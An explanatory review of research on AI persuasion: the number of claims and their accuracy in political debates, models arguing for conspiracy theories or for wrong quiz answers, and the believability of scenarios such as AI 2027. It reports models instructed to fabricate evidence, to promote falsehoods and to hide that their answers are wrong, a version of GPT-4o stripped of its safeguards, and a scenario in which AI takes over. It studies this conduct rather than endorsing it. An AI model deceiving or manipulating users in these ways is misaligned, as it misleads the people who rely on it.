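The content of an explanation may have little effect on readers' confidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 read forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not improve the two models' accuracy on any of five tasks. The researchers also tested a placebo text and concluded that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The size of this effect varied. When the models judged how large a forecast's error was, their confidence averaged 3.81 out of 5 with the underlying data and 3.92 when an explanation was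 added, a difference that was not significant. Human readers may behave differently.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) reports that when Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered factual questions, their wrong answers tended to be longer than their correct ones. This doesn't support relying on length as a sign of accuracy, but the answers were short and had no explanations, so the pattern may not hold for longer text.

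How people engage with explanations may matter more than how much explanation they get. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analyzed 397 conversations about political issues between 152 people and a chatbot. People's confidence in their understanding rose more when explanations made up more of the chatbot's replies, and only part of this was linked to signs of reflection in what they wrote. Explanations were linked to gains in knowledge only through users' engagement, such as reasoning about causes or expressing doubt. The researchers did not assign people to receive more or less explanation, so people who asked for more may have differed from the others to begin with.

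## Do more factual claims persuade, and are they accurate?

The experiments on explanations could not show whether readers responded to the extra words or the extra facts. A much larger study counted factual claims. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but several changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

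### How the experiments worked

The study consisted of three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals. All were adults in the United Kingdom who take online surveys for pay.

Each participant answered three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. One policy was that the country should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants then talked with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. The average conversation about politics lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers instructed the model to win support for the policy without revealing this goal.

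Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, office work or iPhones, but some in the first experiment read a short non-political message instead. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 means that people who discussed the policy ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the model's position than the control group.

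The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and each of the other seven described a strategy. The table gives the results from the third experiment, which tested the newest models.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
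| Information | Present facts, evidence and research | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
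| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

In the second and third experiments, the researchers also tried to make models more persuasive through post-training. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the participant saw only the one that this *reward model* scored highest. The researchers also tried a simpler method, *supervised fine-tuning*, on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

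The researchers had GPT-4o list every checkable statement in a conversation, leaving out common knowledge. The number of these claims is the conversation's *information density*. Another version of GPT-4o then searched the web and rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers repeated both steps for 198 messages. Their average results correlated with the software's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. But all 198 messages came from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this test gives less assurance about the models that made the most claims.

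### Persuasion and the number of claims

Across the three experiments, the information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt, which moved them by 8.3. The next best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the average number of claims under each prompt with the average final opinion. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and opinion was 0.77, but its interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, partly because there were only eight prompts.

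They also estimated how much differences in density could explain differences in persuasion. For every combination of model, prompt and training, they predicted the average number of claims and tested how well this number alone predicted people's final opinions. They compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the combinations themselves. Density accounted for 44% of the variation that the combinations could explain, and for 75% among models that had only their developers' own post-training, with or without the reward model added. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot and don't explain why some people are easier to persuade than others.

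The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so these results don't show what would happen if a model added one more claim to an otherwise identical conversation. The information prompt also told models to use analogies, correct misconceptions and choose facts the person was unlikely to know. The deep canvassing prompt told them to spend the first part of the conversation asking questions, which leaves less room for arguments.

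Several results suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Learning how many other people support a policy may be a weak reason to support it. The reward model made the two Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, but they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest must have come from other features of the replies it selected, perhaps more relevant claims or better wording.

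Participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", and these ratings correlated with persuasion even more strongly than the claim counts did, at 0.90. This supports the idea that information matters, without relying on software to count claims. But people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something.

Later work helps to separate the number of claims from length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words when the analysis included both, and that it also predicted which human persuaders did best. These findings are correlational, and the number of claims is difficult to control directly. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, asking a model to be as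 brief as possible cut its words by 52% and its claims by about a third. Even in a condition called "No Facts", the model made about seven claims per conversation.

### How accurate the claims were

Overall, 81% of the claims in the *Science* study were accurate. In the third experiment, the share was lower when models were prompted to be informative. Each cell of this table gives the average under the other seven prompts, followed by the figure for the information prompt.

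| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

For every model, the information prompt raised the number of claims and the persuasive effect but lowered accuracy, even though it did not ask for false claims. A likely reason is that a model has a limited number of well-supported facts about an issue and produces weaker claims when asked for more.

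GPT-4.5's claims were 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% accurate in the third, even though the issues came from the same list. The older GPT-4o showed a similar rise. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personalization and post-training. They used software to predict which combinations would work best, and then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims each, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. (The inaccurate share of all claims taken together is higher, at 19%, presumably because conversations with many claims tended to be less accurate.)

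The preprint, from July 2025, gives 22.1 claims and 29.7% for the same conversations. It estimates an effect of 26.5 points among participants who initially disagreed with the policy, compared with 26.1 in the authors' manuscript of the published version. The manuscript still describes this effect as 74.3% larger than average, which matches the 26.5 figure; with 26.1, it would be about 72% larger. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, and the main results are the same in both versions, including the 27% advantage of the information prompt, the 0.30 points per claim and the fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%.

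The evidence for a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy comes from particular changes to models, chiefly the information prompt, the reward model and one update to GPT-4o. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, the University of Oxford's summary of the research, describes the trade-off too broadly, as a tendency for more persuasive models to be less accurate. The least persuasive model in the study, the very small Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved opinions by only 1.2 points, and just 40% of its claims were accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them noticeably more or less persuasive.

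### Larger models and different training

Larger models were more persuasive. Among models without special training in persuasion, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The clearest evidence comes from open models that the researchers had given identical post-training, where the gain was 1.83 points. The larger models in this group also made more accurate claims.

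Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, ten times the computing power increased persuasion by an estimated 0.32 points, and the data were consistent with no gain. Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. That difference is slightly larger than the 3.19 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add.

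The share of accurate claims also fell by 12.5 percentage points with the update. Under the seven prompts other than the information prompt, the newer version made 6.5 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these would account for a little over half of its advantage under those prompts. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the two versions or explained exactly how their training differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison which change made the newer one more persuasive. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which the researchers highlighted because the gap was large.

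The reward model provides better evidence about post-training, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models from the leading companies gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

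Newer models may make more claims without any new technique. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the *Science* study.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the information prompt worked so well because false claims are more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because they can be more striking. They told Llama 3.1 405B that it could make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. With this instruction, the model was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, not the cause of the persuasion.

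The conclusion is plausible, but the test was weak because the model barely followed the instruction. Allowing it to fabricate lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that experiment, so participants would have seen roughly one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were several times as persuasive as true ones, an experiment of this size could not have detected the difference.

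In a second, more informative analysis, the researchers compared all the versions of the chatbot to test whether those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. They were not more persuasive in any experiment, and in the third they were significantly less so. In that analysis, an extra accurate claim went with a gain of 0.31 points, and an extra inaccurate one with a gain of only 0.01.

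Taken literally, this would mean participants were good at ignoring false claims, which would be surprising given how often people accept a model's wrong answers. Grok-3's results suggest another explanation. It made the most claims, and they were the least accurate, but it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Its false claims may have put people off, or it may have argued less well in other ways. Accuracy was not randomly assigned, so the analysis cannot separate these two possibilities.

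*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests the opposite. In that study, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, which the paper interprets as a sign that claims persuade whether or not they are true. But the two counts usually rise together, so this difference is only modest evidence. Settling the question would require an experiment that shows people true and false claims that are otherwise alike.

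### Changing an opinion and believing a fact

Participants in the *Science* study rated policies but did not rate how likely the models' claims were to be true, so the results cannot show directly whether people believed the claims more than they should have. Whether Britain should accept higher costs to reach zero emissions depends partly on values, and fact-checking cannot establish that 60 out of 100 is the right level of support. The question about good consequences is closer to a factual prediction, but the researchers averaged the answers to it with those to the other two questions.

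The claims are mostly supporting details, since a policy can be good even if one of the facts offered for it is wrong. More claims can therefore justify more support for the policy, even if a smaller share of them are true. With the newer GPT-4o, a typical conversation under the other prompts contained roughly 7 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones, while one under the information prompt contained 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate. If a participant knows the overall accuracy rate but cannot tell which claims are true, and all the claims are equally relevant, she should give each one 78% of its full weight in the first case and 62% in the second. Since she hears three times as many claims under the information prompt, their total weight should still more than double. The average participant's opinion moved only 30% further. On these numbers alone, people could have been responding too little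 to the additional claims.

This reasoning supports the view that trusting detail is often reasonable, but it assumes that the claims are a fair sample of the evidence. They were not, because a model instructed to win support has little reason to mention opposing facts. Seventeen true facts in favor of a policy are much weaker evidence if the model could have found seventeen against it just as easily. Participants who knew this would discount even the accurate claims, but the models were instructed not to tell them. The study therefore gives some support to the view that detail misleads, though less because people respond to facts than because they may not account for how a model chose them.

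The way the questions were asked is a weaker explanation here than in the Linda problem, because both groups answered the same questions about support and consequences, and those questions had none of the Linda problem's ambiguities. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and adjusted their ratings to match. That could explain part of the immediate effect, but it is less likely to explain the 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o that remained when the first experiment's participants answered again a month later.

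The same follow-up suggests that some of the extra persuasion fades. In the first part of that experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points at first, compared with 6.1 for a single 200-word message from it. After a month, the effects were almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points. This comparison is about conversation, not the number of claims, but it is a reason to be careful about treating an immediate change in a rating as a lasting change in belief.

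A larger change in opinion does not always lead to a larger change in behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an information prompt affected people's support for a petition nearly three times as much as other prompts did, but had about the same effect as those prompts on whether people signed it.

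## Do more capable models make weak claims more persuasive?

Few of the British policy positions were simply true or false, so those conversations could not show whether a more persuasive model leaves people with more accurate beliefs. Testing that requires claims researchers can check, including weak claims, which have little good evidence behind them. An example might be "The city will abolish bus fares next year." A newer model could probably argue for this claim better than an older one, even though the city's finances would be the same.

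Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, describe two possibilities. People may be fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. If so, a model should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth, because it has more and better evidence to cite, and a more capable model should find more of that evidence. Alternatively, people may respond to anything that looks like a fact, since they can't check facts in the middle of a conversation. A model would then be about as persuasive whether its claims were true or false. It might even be more persuasive with false claims, because it could invent whatever evidence sounded best.

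More capable models could make weak claims more persuasive whether or not people can tell good evidence from bad, but true claims would gain more only if people can tell the difference. The *truth advantage* is how much better a persuader does with true claims than with false ones.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the person rated their belief again. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for one was nearly always defending a weak claim.

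The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost almost all of its safeguards through extra training. Belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference between these shifts could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points or lowered it by 12.9. On average, the models were not clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth.

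In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. Belief moved at least 40 points in the model's direction for 16% of them, but for only 7% of those who heard the case for a theory. Many people came to think a theory might have some merit, but few became convinced of it.

In the first experiment, 26.5% of the model's claims for a theory were false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against one. Yet people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and as containing more information that was new to them. They had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the arguments for those theories supported what they already partly believed. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to the reader.

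False statements were not essential to raising belief, though. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations in which the claims for a theory were most accurate still raised belief by about 11 points. In the third, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims for a theory fell to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.55 points, while arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

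People also gave up their new beliefs easily. In the first experiment, after the model had argued for a theory, another copy of it rebutted the false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Because this correction came straight away, the experiment cannot show how long the belief would have lasted without it.

### Newer models on the same task

The fourth experiment gives some idea of what happens as models improve. It randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models kept their usual safeguards, but the prompt allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories. The table compares the other three models with ordinary GPT-4o.

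| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for a theory | Fall in belief when arguing against | False share of claims for a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (second experiment) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

The three newer models moved belief by an average of about 20 points in each direction, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-4o. Taken at face value, this means better models made both the weak claims and the case against them more persuasive, by about the same amount.

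The comparison has several weaknesses. The two experiments had different participants, and those in the later one also wrote social media posts about their theories. Costello and colleagues describe the newer models' effects as broadly similar to GPT-4o's. The newer models also made more false claims, so they may have promoted the theories better by inventing more rather than by arguing better. Claude's results count somewhat against this, since it made the fewest false claims of the three and raised belief the most.

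People's willingness to share posts showed a large truth advantage. After a model had argued against a theory, the proportion of people who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When models argued for a theory, none raised that proportion by more than 8.8 points. Perhaps people worry about their reputations when they share something doubtful. A higher rating on a private scale may also be a weaker commitment than it looks.

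### Models and paid human persuaders

A quiz is a cleaner test than a conspiracy theory because each question has one right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partners chose the answer they had argued for.

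| Persuader | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood, while human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. Claude's larger lead over humans for wrong answers is misleading because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who already get 70% right have less room to improve than to get worse.

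People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of getting a question right. Claude roughly doubled those odds when it argued for the right answer and roughly halved them when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders multiplied them by 1.5 and divided them by 1.4, respectively. Measured in odds, Claude was more persuasive than humans in both cases, by a similar margin.

The effects were less balanced in a follow-up with DeepSeek-V3. The questions were partly different and included finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek was more effective when it argued for wrong answers, lowering accuracy by 17.5 points and the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.2. When it argued for right answers, it raised accuracy by 8.3 points and the odds by a factor of 1.7.

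Claude's messages on each question averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for human persuaders. Longer messages tended to be more persuasive, but this link was no longer significant once Liu and colleagues accounted for other features of the language. Words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", still predicted persuasion. Claude may therefore have gained more from sounding certain than from writing more, although the researchers did not vary certainty and length separately.

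### When people already know the answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn which advisers to trust. Participants answered 30 short reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

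In the third experiment, the adviser was right about all of the first four questions for some people and wrong about all four for others. The fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded people.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | People not told the correct answers | People told the correct answer after each question |
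|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

The result suggests that, without feedback, people did not learn to distrust a bad adviser. Even some who had resisted its wrong answers earlier seem not to have concluded anything about its next answer. The result does not show that people prefer bad advisers, because the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

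Other participants saw only a one-line hint that named the "correct" answer and gave no reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This is stronger evidence of undeserved belief than most studies of explanations provide, because the answer was always wrong and any extra belief in it was a mistake.

The results from the earlier questions are more favorable to conversation. Among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, a hint changed 25% of answers when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. A conversation changed 81% when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. Conversation therefore added 56 percentage points when the adviser was right and only 16 when it was wrong. Some false answers are hard to defend. One question asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day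 was half as big as on day 10. When models had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, they gave up and admitted the mistake 54% of the time.

The truth had no average advantage in the conspiracy experiments. This may be because the advantage depended on how confident people had been beforehand, which Jones and colleagues found when they pooled the model conversations from all four of their experiments.

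| Person's initial confidence | Chance that the model persuades them when it is right | Chance that the model persuades them when it is wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Most of the change comes from people who were confident in a correct answer and hard to talk out of it. Costello and colleagues had asked for theories that people were unsure about, and Jones and colleagues also found almost no advantage among people who were unsure. This is a problem for people who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Confidence isn't a reliable defense either, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject didn't resist persuasion any better.

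The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues did become more resistant to Claude as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, mainly because the quiz takers grew less willing to accept its wrong answers. Unlike the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, they earned money for being right, so they may have read the arguments more carefully.

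### Whether better persuaders weaken the advantage of truth

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When human advisers disagreed with a participant on the last question, they won the participant over 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one. GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time. Its lead over humans was 13 points for true answers and 30 for false ones, which suggests that greater persuasiveness may increase belief in false answers more than in true ones. But the difference between those leads was not statistically significant, and part of it may be because people find it hard to defend answers they think are false. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly themselves.

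A model may also be more persuasive when arguing for the truth because its training already led it to favor the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favored, although their arguments for the opposite position tended to be rated higher in quality in side-by-side comparisons. If a model favored a wrong answer, it would then be more persuasive when arguing for the falsehood.

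*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives a better idea of which abilities make models persuasive. It compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practiced against the model and saw what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results.

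The models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced the models' factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Their advantage therefore seems to have come largely from producing more material, not from arguing better with the same amount. This fits the earlier finding that models persuade more when they make more claims, though the limits also made people wait longer for replies.

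People in this study could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, a model that can produce more claims should be able to strengthen a weak case as well as a good one.

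But the study did not test weak cases, because the debaters had voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

### Ability to persuade and willingness to mislead

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined to take part in 15.6%. As a result, belief in the theories fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for them. Because GPT-5.2 usually didn't comply, this result is weak evidence of how persuasively it could argue for a falsehood. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied between 88% and 97% of the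 time.

The same distinction helps explain why the instruction to be accurate worked on GPT-4o. With that instruction, the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, often because it ended up arguing against it, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.55 points, the other conversations must have raised belief by about 7.84:

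0.852 × 7.84 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55.

Without the instruction, the rise was 11.9 points. The instruction would therefore have cut the effect by about 4 points even if the model had argued for every theory. The other 3 points or so of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to comply, but on these figures noncompliance explains a little less than half of it. This estimate is rough, because the theories the model would not defend may also have been the hardest to defend.

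Newer models are not always less willing to mislead. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted to participants that the answer it was defending was wrong. It did so in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had a false answer to defend, counting only the questions later used with GPT-5. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, about a third of them in defense of false answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may simply be better at following instructions. That ability is usually useful, but here it removed one way for people to discover the truth.

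These experiments tested deliberate persuasion, so they do not show how convincing a more capable model's mistakes would be. Most chatbot users are not talking to a model that someone has told to deceive them, so if a model wrongly predicts that bus fares will disappear, it has probably made a mistake. A model that refuses to promote falsehoods can still mislead people in this way, because it can refuse only the falsehoods it detects.

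### The missing experiment

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an older study, comes closest to measuring the effect of ability on its own. Models argued for right or wrong answers, and a judge decided which was correct. The researchers made models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and using the one most likely to win. When a single model advised the judge, this helped wrong answers more than right ones, and judges became less accurate. But judges became more accurate with more persuasive models if two of them argued for opposite answers.

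The paper suggests that the single advisers had more room to improve at defending wrong answers, because their training had already made them good at defending right ones. If so, the truth advantage could shrink as persuaders improve, at least when people hear only one side. But choosing the best of several drafts makes the same model more persuasive, which is different from using a more capable one. Hackenburg and colleagues compared larger models with smaller ones, but on political positions with no agreed answers.

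None of these studies had successive models argue for the same weak claim from the same evidence. Researchers could, for example, write a short file of facts about a city's finances and ask an old model and several newer ones to argue that the city will abolish bus fares. Each model would use only those facts and write the same number of words. Readers would rate how likely the claim is before and after reading one of the arguments. Because all the models would have the same facts, a newer model that raised the ratings more would usually be persuading readers without giving them better evidence.

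A newer model that raises belief in a weak claim more than older models do might be explaining the evidence more clearly. Testing this would require the models to argue against the weak claim too, and to argue for and against a strong claim with its own file of facts. Clearer explanations should help readers see which claim has better evidence, so newer models should raise belief in the strong claim more than in the weak one. If they raised belief in both equally, they would be getting better at persuading people without helping them judge the evidence. Researchers would need to count refusals separately, so that they don't mistake a model that declined to argue for the weak claim for a poor persuader.

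## Are detailed scenarios and forecasts believed too much?

Unlike a quiz answer, a scenario set in 2030 can't be checked right away, so readers must decide how much to believe it years before anyone knows what happened. Language models can now also write scenarios about a reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write stories about how a future event would affect them.

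Users first answer questions about things like their work and daily routines. One AI agent writes an opening that fits their circumstances, another predicts how the event would affect them, and a third works out a plot. The user then continues the opening for six or seven minutes, while a fourth agent suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group wrote about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants for specialists. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer disappeared after a new treatment. A third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, had the same design but used a cyberattack on satellites as the event. The table shows how much higher the first group scored than the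 others, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Event | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Science funding cuts | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Psychological closeness | Satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Science funding cuts | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Support for the policy | Satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

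Closeness rose by similar amounts in both experiments, but attitudes about satellites changed much more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. The story had almost no effect on the attitudes of people who knew more about that subject.

The questions about closeness covered whether people could imagine the effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. None of the questions about closeness or attitudes measured how likely people thought the event was. The closeness results therefore don't show that people believed the event would happen, even though psychologists often treat unlikely events as one kind of "distant" event. The nearest question was whether the scenario, if it did happen to them, would play out as in their story. A person could firmly agree and still think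 the event would almost certainly never happen.

The change in attitudes doesn't show that credence rose either. In the satellite study, about a third of the comments on what worked were about how much daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. Suppose a participant gives a serious attack a 2% chance, then realizes it would do her twice as much harm as she had thought. She has a good reason to support more spending on security, even though her estimate is still 2%. If the story had instead raised her estimate to 10% without giving her any evidence, the rise would be undeserved credence. The experiments don't show which of these happened.

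Some details made people reject the story. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave for both the science story's success and its failure. One wrote that "14 months for a wait time across all places seemed unrealistic". Others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts would cause it. In the satellite study, 29 of 78 substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, yet the effect on attitudes was larger in that study. A reader who rejects the 14-month figure is right to reject the story as written, but a nine-month wait would also be a serious consequence of the cuts.

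### The reasons for detail in *AI 2027*

The best-documented dispute over a detailed AI scenario is about *AI 2027*, which was written by people, not by an AI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how the fictional company OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over AI research and become far more capable than people. In one ending the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a slowdown prevents this. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

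The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that the group writes in such detail because turning a plan into a story forces the writer to keep asking what happens next, which exposes gaps. While drafting a later scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but realized that much of the technology for verifying compliance did not exist. The group added a program to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed its real policy priorities. A one-line proposal for a pause would have hidden the problem.

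This justifies writing a scenario, but not believing it. The AI Futures Project accepts that a plausible story in which a policy works is not enough to show that the policy is good. It also warns that a story does not show which parts its writers are confident about, since it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability". It adds that writers may become more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over, and may overestimate the chance of a scenario because describing it in detail makes it easier to imagine than the alternatives.

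Detail also gives other people something to correct. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a reader's post, goes through the story scene by scene and questions, for instance, whether AI would make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026, and whether the White House could set up an oversight committee in a month. Other readers then corrected the post. It had questioned whether stealing a model would help terrorists get around its safeguards, and a commenter explained that anyone with a copy can easily retrain it. A vague prediction that AI will speed up research would not have prompted the post or the corrections to it.

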